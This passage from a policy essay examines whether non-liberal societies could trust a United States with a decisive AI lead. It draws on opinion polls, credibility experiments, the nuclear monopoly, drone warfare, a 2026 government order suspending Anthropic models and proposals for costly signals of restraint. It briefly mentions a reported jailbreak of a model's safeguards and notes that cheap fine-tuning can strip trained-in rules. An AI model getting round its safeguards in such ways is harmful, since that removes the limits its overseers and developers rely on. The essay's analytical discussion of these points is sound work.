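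### Non-liberal publics and their governments

Countries with weak or incomplete liberal institutions disagree widely about the United States. These are some of Pew's results from spring 2026:

| Public | Favourable view of US | Favourable view of China | Confidence in Trump | Confidence in Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 15% | 90% | 12% | 83% |
| Malaysia | 19% | 75% | 13% | 66% |
| West Bank and East Jerusalem | 9% | 57% | 4% | 40% |
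| Indonesia | 29% | 72% | 20% | 62% |
| Turkey | 13% | 43% | 6% | 32% |
| Nigeria | 63% | 78% | 65% | 62% |

Governments are often friendlier to the United States than their people are. In June 2025 Pakistan's government said it would nominate Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize, but the following spring only 12% of Pakistanis had confidence in him. Turkey belongs to NATO and hosts American forces, although barely one Turk in eight likes the United States. TRT World (2025), a Turkish state broadcaster, describes a similar contrast at a technology conference in Qatar in February 2025. A journalist asked the audience whether it agreed with Alexandr Wang, head of the American company Scale AI, that America must win the "AI war". Two people raised their hands. Earlier that day, Qatar's government had signed a five-year agreement with Wang's company to use AI in public services. The show of hands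 is only an anecdote, but the agreement shows that a government may rely on American AI regardless of what such an audience thinks.

Wars have moved opinion quickly in Muslim countries. In Pew's surveys, the share of Indonesians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 61% in 2002 to 15% in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq. The share had recovered to 63% in 2009, when Barack Obama, who had lived in Indonesia as a child, became president. It was 55% in 2023 and 29% in 2026. The 2003 survey also found that 53% of Kuwaitis were at least somewhat worried that the United States might one day threaten their country, twelve years after American troops drove the Iraqi army out.

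The research network Arab Barometer was interviewing Tunisians when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. About 40% of those interviewed before the attack viewed the United States favourably. Within a few weeks of the Israeli bombing of Gaza, the figure was closer to 10%. Few events other than the war could have caused such a large drop so quickly. Around the turn of the year, the Arab Center, which runs the Arab Opinion Index, polled 8,000 people in 16 Arab countries. Of these, 94% thought the American response to the war was bad, and 51% named the United States as the greatest threat to the region's security, about twice the share who named Israel.

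Pollsters working with the University of Maryland measured trust more directly than favourability ratings do, by asking Iranians whether the United States would keep its side of the nuclear deal. In September 2015, two months after the deal was reached, about four in ten doubted that it would. By June 2016 about seven in ten did, although Obama was still in office and had lifted the sanctions the deal covered. Many Iranians had expected more trade than they got. In January 2018, four months before Trump withdrew from the deal, 67% agreed that it showed it was not worthwhile for Iran to make concessions.

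That poll was done by telephone, in a country that jails dissidents. GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands, recruits Iranians anonymously online and finds far more hostility to their government. In December 2022, 81% of its respondents inside Iran rejected the Islamic Republic. Its volunteers are not a random sample, so neither method gives a reliable picture of the whole country.

Fear distorts survey answers in China too. When researchers asked Chinese people directly whether they supported the Communist Party, more than 90% said yes. Support fell to between 50% and 70% in a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. State media add a further problem, because people may sincerely repeat what censors have allowed them to hear. Democracy Without Borders makes this point about citizens' ratings of their own governments, and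 it probably applies to their views of foreign governments as well.

### Experiments on promises of restraint

Opinion polls can measure distrust but are poor at showing what causes it. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested two possible causes by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary 2025 crisis, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls, and says it looks forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. Some also read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

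Respondents then judged whether China would leave American forces in the region alone if the United States gave in. On a scale from 0 (least confidence in China) to 4, Chinese military superiority lowered their confidence by 0.18 points, and the good record with Vietnam raised it by 0.34 points. The good record also made them about 13% less willing to resist the demand, without making China's threats any less believable. It helped a strong China about as much as a weak one. These results support the theory that power makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, and suggest that a state can partly make up for this by behaving well.

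The effects were modest. Average confidence in China was 1.72 among people who read about the bad record and 2.06, close to the middle of the scale, among those who read about the good one. Reading about one kept agreement therefore moved people from mild distrust to uncertainty. A longer record might do more, although respondents already had views of China and might have stayed wary anyway.

*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) compared how a broken commitment affects Americans' trust in a rival and in an ally. In May 2024, 1,515 Americans read a scenario in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. All of them then rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments. Learning about the broken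 commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 and Japan's by 0.16. The share who would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. The share who would believe Japan fell by 5 points, which could have been due to chance.

People seem to forgive friendly countries more readily. If this holds in other countries, the United States would lose a good deal of trust among Iranians if it broke a promise to Iran, but much less among its allies, whose cooperation it needs more. Takei's respondents also still wanted to work on shared concerns with a country they distrusted, which further limits the penalty for breaking a promise.

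Evidence is mixed on whether voters punish their own leaders for breaking promises. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) argued that a public that values consistency should punish a leader who breaks a promise to stay out of a conflict. Their experiment found that Americans disapproved more of a president who did this. Takei and a colleague repeated the experiment in a 2023 study and did not find the effect. The doubts that Patell and Guest raised about American voters therefore remain reasonable but unconfirmed.

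Foreigners must also believe that a leader who broke his word would lose support at home. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) reports an October 2025 experiment in which 1,404 Americans were told about a foreign leader in a dispute over an American military base. When the leader made a threat and then backed down, respondents expected his approval to fall by 27 points in a democracy and by 30 in a dictatorship, a difference too small to be meaningful. They also did not find a democracy's threats more believable. The experiment tested threats rather than promises of restraint, but it does not support the idea that foreigners trust a leader's word more because he faces elections.

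All these respondents were American, and in the first two experiments they mostly judged Chinese promises. Researchers have done far less work on how Chinese or Iranian people would judge American promises. *Audience Cost for Conflict Escalation after Pledging Restraint* (2025) describes an experiment on Chinese respondents, but it tested whether they would punish their own leaders for escalating a dispute after promising not to.

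### What leaders believe

The leaders who negotiate treaties may reason differently from ordinary people. In a 2018 study, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon put a hypothetical crisis to 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Some read that the other country's leader had made a public threat or mobilised troops. Each of these steps made the politicians, like a sample of the Israeli public, think the leader was more likely to stand firm. How much the politicians believed such signals depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. However, Israel is a democracy, and these politicians were judging threats rather than promises of restraint.

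Historical records offer some evidence about non-liberal leaders. Cebul and colleagues quote Iraq's Tariq Aziz, who told UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s that however much Iraq complied, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". They also cite Thomas Christensen's study of Mao Zedong's Korean War telegrams. Christensen concluded that when American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao decided war with the United States was inevitable and stopped believing American promises of restraint. Both men had reasons to exaggerate their fears to some audiences, but Mao's telegrams were private, and he went to war.

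### The dispute over reputation

Political scientists disagree about whether leaders use a state's past conduct at all when they judge its credibility. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. Mercer was writing about resolve, but if he is right, a non-liberal government would treat American interventions as evidence of American character and give little credit for restraint, which it would attribute to circumstances. Takei's result for China and Japan fits this pattern.

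Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied how leaders judged their opponents during the crises of the late 1930s and the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. He concluded that they looked at current power and interests and gave little weight to the past. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western governments kept taking his threats seriously because Soviet military power was growing.

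Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in 2015 that studying crises hides much of the effect of reputation. States known for standing firm face fewer challenges, so many cases in which reputation worked never became crises. Using data on disputes among many states, they found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. Their argument about missing cases is convincing, but like Press, they studied whether a state would fight.

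Todd Sechser's 2016 study of threats between states is more directly about restraint. He found that targets were more likely to resist a demand from a state that had a history of aggression against them, was nearby, or could project power far from home, probably because they expected further demands if they gave in. Cebul and colleagues point out that Sechser's data cannot prove this explanation, but they found the same concern when they asked people about it directly in their own experiment.

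The evidence suggests that past conduct matters, though probably less than present power and interests. Even if Press is right that past conduct doesn't matter, that would not help the United States gain trust, because governments that looked only at power would fear a state with a decisive lead however well it had behaved.

A reputation may also belong to a leader more than to a country. Renshon, Dafoe and Paul Huth found in 2018 that people tie reputations more closely to leaders who have a lot of influence over policy, but that some reputations outlast an administration. Similarly, Pew found that median confidence in the American president fell by 33 points between 2023 and 2026, from 54% under Joe Biden to 21% under Trump, while favourable views of the country fell by 22. A new president might win back much of this goodwill, as Obama did in Indonesia, but people who have seen it come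 and go have less reason to rely on a permanent promise.

### Trust and dependence

Liking a country is different from being willing to depend on it. In 2026, 81% of Filipinos called the United States a reliable partner, though only 56% had a favourable view of it. China claims waters off their coast, which gives them a practical reason to rely on the United States. Nigerians and Kenyans like both the United States and China, but that does not mean they want either country to make the final decisions about how AI affects them. None of these surveys measured whether people would accept a promise of restraint from a state they could neither resist nor leave.

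## How a decisive AI lead would change what restrains a liberal power

Even against weak countries, the United States has had to consider soldiers' deaths, expense and retaliation, as well as the reactions of allies, voters and its own officials. A decisive AI lead would probably weaken most of these constraints. With such a lead, the United States might therefore act with less restraint than it has since 1945.

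### What has held liberal powers back

In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and within days Bill Clinton set a date for leaving Somalia. If machines did the fighting, most of the pressure to withdraw that comes from such deaths would disappear. Machines might also kill fewer foreign civilians, because they could wait before firing without putting a soldier's life at risk. Attacks could then kill fewer people and also be easier for a government to order.

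AI might change occupation more than it changes battle. Since 1991 American forces have usually beaten weaker armies quickly, but governing the country afterward has been slow and expensive. Fear of that burden helped stop George H. W. Bush at the Iraqi border and has probably protected Cuba. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, think AI could let the military replace people with drones and shrink its budget without losing combat power. If AI could also translate, patrol streets and track insurgents, occupations might become cheap too. Better forecasts might instead persuade a president that a coup or an invasion would fail. But the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though its intelligence analysts had warned that January that an occupied Iraq could break into violent factions.

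A target's ability to retaliate has been among the more dependable restraints, and a decisive lead would by definition remove it. Patell and Guest stress that such a lead may be impossible, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. If the lead were large but not decisive, Russia and China would keep their protection, while Iran and Venezuela would lose what little they have. American interventions increased after 1991, which counts against the argument that a safer America would be gentler because fear of Soviet gains lay behind many of the Cold War coups.

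Allies have sometimes refused to let a liberal power use their territory, as Turkey refused the United States in 2003. A state with long-range drones would need fewer foreign bases, but it would still need hardware. According to the CSIS paper, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have chip-making expertise that the United States cannot easily reproduce, and China processes 90% of rare earths. Those countries might have more influence over an AI power than they had over the army that invaded Iraq, at least until the United States could do without their expertise and materials.

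Voters would have little time to object to a campaign that ended in a weekend, and little reason to if no Americans died. AI might help journalists uncover secret operations sooner, but exposure did not stop the contra war.

Soldiers and officials who leak secrets or refuse to cooperate are a less predictable check. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and Vietnamese villagers to stop the killing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971. Such people are rare, and the officials who planned the coups in Iran and Guatemala mostly kept quiet. But a president who needs thousands of people to cooperate cannot be sure that all of them will. This check weakens if AI needs few operators. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei describes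 this danger as too few "fingers on the button". Developers could train an AI system to be more reliable than soldiers at either refusing unlawful orders or obeying them.

### A larger gain from breaking the promise

In the earlier example, where two states shared 100 units a year, the stronger one would keep its promise only if breaking it carried a penalty of more than 30. Suppose a decisive AI lead lets it take 98 units by spending 2. It nets 96 instead of the promised 50, so the penalty must be more than 46. The required penalty has risen by about half, while the voters, allies and victims who might impose it have become weaker.

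AI may also increase the total to be shared. If it grows to 1,000 units and the other proportions stay the same, the stronger state gains 460 by breaking its promise. A penalty of 50 units, which would have been just enough to deter this before, is now far too small. A state that already has 500 units might care little about another 460. This is a serious reason for hope, since a very rich country has less need of anyone's oil or markets. But governments have also intervened for security and ideology, and wealth does less to satisfy those motives.

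### The nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. It dropped two on Japan, which could not reply in kind, and killed well over 100,000 people. It knew its monopoly would not last, but it never attacked the Soviet Union to keep it. Some people wanted it to use the advantage while it could. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy. In September 1950, Harry Truman told Americans that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries. The same month, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to.

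The American nuclear monopoly is probably the best evidence that a liberal power can be the only state with a terrible weapon and not use it against its main rival. Yet the monopoly gave the United States much less power than a decisive AI lead would. The country had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender or stopping the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Truman therefore had strong practical reasons for restraint as well as moral ones. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) found that support for preventive war was surprisingly common among American officers and officials in the early nuclear age, which suggests that the moral objection was far from universal.

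Washington also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would control atomic energy, and the United States would destroy its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side asked the other to take the risk during the transition, and the plan failed.

American restraint did not extend to smaller kinds of attack. In June 1948 the National Security Council authorised secret sabotage and subversion against hostile states, including help for resistance movements. AI would be useful for this sort of work. It might shut down a power grid for an afternoon or find a general willing to join a coup. Most leaders are horrified at the thought of using an atomic bomb, which can do little except destroy a city, but no comparable taboo has developed against these uses of AI.

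The timing might also differ. Truman's government expected to lose its nuclear lead within years, which gave it a reason to strike early. A state whose AI lead was growing would not have that reason, but it would also lack the motive for restraint that Ikenberry describes, the expectation of decline.

### After 1991, and armed drones

The United States showed some restraint when the Soviet Union collapsed. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of nearly all American short-range nuclear weapons from overseas without waiting for a treaty. Congress then paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. But a Pentagon planning draft that leaked in March 1992 made preventing the rise of a new rival the first objective, and officials softened it after an outcry. The United States had a mixed record over the following decades, when it was still far from a decisive lead.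 Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and the war in Iraq killed nearly 4,500 American service members. An "eternal 1991" built on AI might remove such dangers to the United States, which made its power after 1991 bearable for other countries.

Armed drones allow a narrower test because they remove the risk to the pilot but leave most other restraints in place. In survey experiments for *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations counted 542 strikes, mostly by drones, in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Barack Obama, roughly ten times as many as under George W. Bush. Bush had few armed drones for much of his presidency, so the increase partly reflects supply. Still, it is hard to imagine Obama sending pilots or commandos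 into those countries more than 500 times.

Machines can also make a crisis less dangerous. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had military professionals play through imaginary confrontations. They were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, but retaliated less when the other side shot a drone down. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

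American drones have mostly flown where the local government tolerated them or could not shoot them down, and they have killed individuals and small groups. Drones cannot run a conquered country. If removing only the risk to pilots made force this much easier to choose, removing several restraints at once could have a considerably larger effect, though the drone studies don't show how large.

### AI in Caracas, Tehran and the Pentagon

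The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro and in the opening attack on Iran. These reports do not establish that either operation depended on the model, or that Trump would have held back without it. The United States was already so much stronger than Venezuela that AI cannot have made much difference to whether a raid was possible.

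A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is better evidence of who can refuse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and that partners such as Palantir, a data-analysis company, ran Claude on classified networks. Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon soon reached an agreement with OpenAI, which said its terms contained similar limits.

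A company can therefore refuse an order much as an official can, but the government can punish it and look for another supplier. Foreigners would gain little from these particular limits anyway. The first protects only Americans, and while the second might spare some foreigners, Anthropic defended it largely by arguing that current models were not reliable enough, and better models would remove that objection. Neither limit would stop the military from using Claude to plan the overthrow of a foreign government.

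### The access order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for everyone.

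The letter, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

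The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from four members of the House, cites a more specific rule about foreign military intelligence. Its signatories asked Lutnick to confirm that he had relied on this rule and to say whether he had skipped a required public notice process. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick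 stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the model had weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to report malicious activity to the government and work with it on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. He also said that the government had been making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

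The order broke no known promise, since the United States had not guaranteed anyone access to these models. It is evidence of how the American government behaves when nothing binds it. The order treated allies no better than rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but British citizens lost access along with everyone else. Amodei's coalition would offer its members a share in the benefits of AI, and the order showed that one official could withdraw such a share in an afternoon without consulting the members.

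There are less alarming interpretations. Officials may have had a real security concern, and a government that did nothing about a dangerous model would be a poor guardian of AI. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* reports a claim by some of Anthropic's sympathisers that the White House was retaliating for the company's limits on military use. If they were right, foreigners were caught up in a domestic dispute, which would hardly reassure them.

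The quick reversal is also weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, the order hurt American customers and a company preparing to go public. Foreigners benefited from the pressure this created. If companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off foreigners without Americans noticing.

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access to American models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026), an opinion article by the strategist Jake Sotiriadis, reports similar demands from Europe to the Gulf. Days after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu released a nearly comparable model that anyone could download and run. Sotiriadis is wary of Chinese models but considers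 the fear of losing access to American ones legitimate. He proposes giving trusted partners durable access under published rules. For now, competition from China gives the United States a reason to treat its customers well, and a decisive American lead would remove that reason.

### Patell and Guest on making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI lead to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival as countries. This assurance is meant to prevent the early attack that Fearon's theory predicts. It would cover much less than a promise of noninterference. Sanctions, election meddling and a good deal of sabotage need not threaten a country's survival, and most of the harm in the American record is of these lesser kinds. Even if adversaries fully believed the assurance,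 Cuba or Iran would still be exposed to much of what they have already experienced.

The political scientist Kai Quek sorted costly signals into four kinds, based on when a state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost by keeping its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | Reputation lost after a public pledge |
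| Sunk | Now | No | Money already spent on training AI to follow rules |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | No | Continuing to pay for that work |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | Assets left with a third party and returned for good behaviour |

Suppose the United States may be either restrained, and gain nothing from trampling a rival, or aggressive, and gain 46 units, as in the example above. It spends 20 units on a sunk cost to show good faith. Once it has the lead, an aggressive government can trample its rival and end up with 26 (46 − 20), or hold back and end up with −20. It will trample the rival, and would even if the sunk cost were 200, because the money is gone either way. An aggressive government will also pay the 20 willingly, since it has more to gain than a restrained one from keeping the rival calm until the lead arrives. So the rival can't learn from the payment which kind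 of government it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the state loses the money only if it breaks its promise. If $V_D$ is what an aggressive government gains from dominance and $m$ is the penalty, both kinds of government hold back when

$$V_D \leq m$$

The rival still cannot tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to know. However, $m$ is hard to make large enough. Reputation is unlikely to be worth 46 to a state that no longer needs other states' cooperation, though Patell and Guest think it would be worth something, because leading a prosperous world is in some ways better than ruling as a hated tyrant.

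They also examine what happens if leaders may change. Let $p$ be the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive before it has the lead, $V_B$ the rival's loss if it is trampled, and $c$ its loss from a preventive war. The rival keeps the peace only if

$$p \leq \frac{c}{V_B}$$

If being trampled is ten times as bad as a preventive war, war is the better choice once the chance of being trampled exceeds 10%. If each new president brings a 5% chance of an aggressive government, the total risk is just under 10% after two changes of president and about 14% after three. A binding penalty would also solve this, provided that no later president valued dominance more than avoiding the penalty. The penalty for leaving the Iran nuclear deal was too small to deter Trump.

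The United States could solve the problem most surely by making itself unable to trample anyone, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, or that refuses to use them whatever its operators say. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that the country had no secret models, perhaps by tracking most of its computing power. AI that helped only with ordinary science could still lead to new weapons, and a safe model might help build an unsafe successor.

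A more modest step would be to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. The United States already accepts this rule in the UN Charter, and the AI it uses would then be trained to follow it. But anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo such training, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a government might demand a version without the rule. The rule would also conflict with Amodei's wish to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, so supporters of an American lead would have to choose between the two.

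Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. The president must normally tell the intelligence committees about a covert operation before it starts. But he can tell only eight senior members, or report the operation after it starts "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed. He can also keep the full committees uninformed past 180 days by declaring that extraordinary circumstances continue. Closing these gaps would address a weakness that the Cold War coups exposed. A new law would need careful wording, because one earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. Congress would also have to be willing to object, but it has often supported interventions it knew about.

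Patell and Guest's most promising reducible cost is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If the United States attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips have an advantage over money because their value should rise with the value of AI, although they age quickly. The United States might capture the chips while striking its rival, but two simultaneous attacks are harder than one. A host that depended on American protection might also hesitate to act. The United States has never accepted anything like this, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely to do so today.

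They consider weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and automatic penalties that would disable American systems after a first strike. They cite as a partial precedent the "snapback" clause that accompanied the Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but they penalized Iran, and the clause imposed no penalty on the United States for leaving the deal.

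Patell and Guest conclude that if a rival is sure that America will gain a decisive lead and that America wants to trample it, reassuring it would take major policy efforts and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, where the rival doubts that such a lead is possible or expects to catch up. Several weak measures together might be enough to prevent a war in those cases. That is plausible, but their proposals therefore work best when the lead is least decisive. A society that wants protection after America has gained the lead would need the chips abroad, the verified limits on AI or something equally strong.

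### Keeping the ability to resist

Other strategists would rather prevent one state from gaining so much power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to AI dominance, and think the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from seeking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks relying on this threat would leave both sides ready to start a war on ambiguous evidence. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons.

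Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. He admits there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so he would also have the United States watch Chinese progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling behind. Most of all, he wants it to disperse and protect its AI systems and infrastructure, so that an attacker could never expect to escape retaliation. He believes AI will improve unevenly and in many small steps, which would make a sudden bid for dominance impossible, but if he is wrong, these protections may come too late.

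His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think the United States should give up the idea of winning a race and prepare to ride out the transition, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy would make Americans less afraid, and perhaps less likely to attack first, but it includes no promise to anyone else. The CSIS paper recommends restraint because it suits American interests, arguing that Chinese progress in AI does not threaten the survival of the United States. A later president who saw those interests differently could drop the policy at once.

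Mazarr's plan fits the historical record better than one that relies on promises alone, since the United States has been most careful with countries that could retaliate. But only a few countries could follow it. China can disperse its data centres and threaten to retaliate. Cuba, by contrast, cannot keep its power grid running. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing began in September 2026 is an obvious place to negotiate the mutual pledge he wants, and China could punish an American breach. Smaller non-liberal societies would be in Castro's position in 1962, relying on a bargain between two larger powers.

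## How much weight the record should carry

A weak state can expect the United States to leave it alone without trusting the United States. North Korea has good reason to predict that American troops will not cross its border, but its artillery and nuclear weapons would deter a hostile president about as well as a friendly one. A decisive AI lead would remove that kind of protection. A non-liberal society would then need some other reason to expect restraint, and philosophers disagree about which reasons amount to trust.

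### Prediction and trust

Hardin (2002) argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* that a weaker party has reason to trust a stronger one that wants their relationship to continue, because the stronger party then has its own motive to look after the weaker one's interests. He calls this encapsulated interest.

American dealings with Pakistan show how long such trust can last between states. In 1979 Jimmy Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment, which restricted aid to countries that acquired enrichment technology outside international safeguards. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Congress waived the ban because the United States needed Pakistan as a route for arming the Afghan resistance. A second law, the Pressler Amendment of 1985, required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1989, although American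 intelligence had been following Pakistan's progress toward a bomb for years. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, George H. W. Bush declined to certify. The United States stopped its aid and withheld 28 fighter aircraft for which Pakistan had already paid about $650 million.

The United States broke no promise to Pakistan, because the condition was written into law and Pakistan was building a bomb. But it enforced the condition only once it no longer needed Pakistan's help. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, the Pakistani writer Zeeshan Ahmad (2026) cites both laws as grounds for doubting American offers of AI, and complains that Washington had "leased" its expertise to Pakistan without really sharing it. If Hardin is right about trust, a decisive AI lead would leave Pakistan and Vietnam little basis for trusting the United States, since it would need very little from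 them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* objects that someone can meet Hardin's condition for bad reasons. Its example is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well enough to keep them, but only because he likes to fantasise about them. He has an interest in the relationship, but few people would call him trustworthy. A hegemon that protects a foreign ruler for his oil is in a similar position.

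Under Annette Baier's theory, trust requires more than shared interests. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she described it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Someone who counts on another person's fear or fixed habits merely relies on that person, and can be disappointed but not betrayed. By this standard, North Korea relies on the United States but does not trust it.

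Baier (1997) explains in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* that trust need not begin with a voluntary act, so "accepted" does not have to mean freely chosen. An infant, for example, trusts its parents without deciding to. But trust does require some confidence in the other side's good will, and a country can be vulnerable without having any. In December 2025 Uganda gave the American government seven years' access to nine health-data systems in return for up to $1.7 billion in aid, according to the Greek site Dnews, which draws on an investigation by ProPublica. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan official responsible for digital health, showed no trust when he said that taking the deal meant exploitation and refusing it meant death.

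Baier thinks even a well-meaning person can betray trust by taking charge of more than she was entrusted with, like a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better purple and paints it. A liberal power that promised to leave a society alone and then tried to improve it would be doing much the same, even if its motives were sincere.

Baier also doubts that promises work well between unequal parties. They suit people with roughly equal power to punish a breach, and she thinks that people without that power, such as women in traditional marriages or former slaves, need "watchful distrust". She proposes that a relationship of trust is morally decent only if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on. A hegemon that counted on weaker countries' sense of powerlessness to keep them cooperative would fail this test, because those countries would start looking for a way out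 once they realised this.

Both theories are mainly about people, and it is hard to say what good will would mean for a country with regular elections. Hardin's account is easier to apply to states because outsiders can at least investigate a state's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes "therapeutic" trust, as when parents lend the car to a teenager who may well misuse it, hoping that this will make him more responsible. A weak society might trust a hegemon in the same spirit, but unlike the parents, it could not take the power back if the hegemon misused it.

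### How far one broken promise should move an estimate

Past conduct can still improve a prediction. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision. Suppose a foreign government thinks that an American leader is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive. A restrained leader breaks a given promise with probability 0.2, and an aggressive one with probability 0.6. These numbers are invented. If the leader breaks a promise, the probability that he is restrained falls from 0.50 to

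$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

If he keeps the next one, it rises again, but only to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.4} = 0.40$$

A broken promise is stronger evidence than a kept one because restrained leaders rarely break their word, while aggressive leaders keep theirs fairly often. In this example, a broken promise cuts the odds that the leader is restrained to a third of what they were, and a kept promise doubles them.

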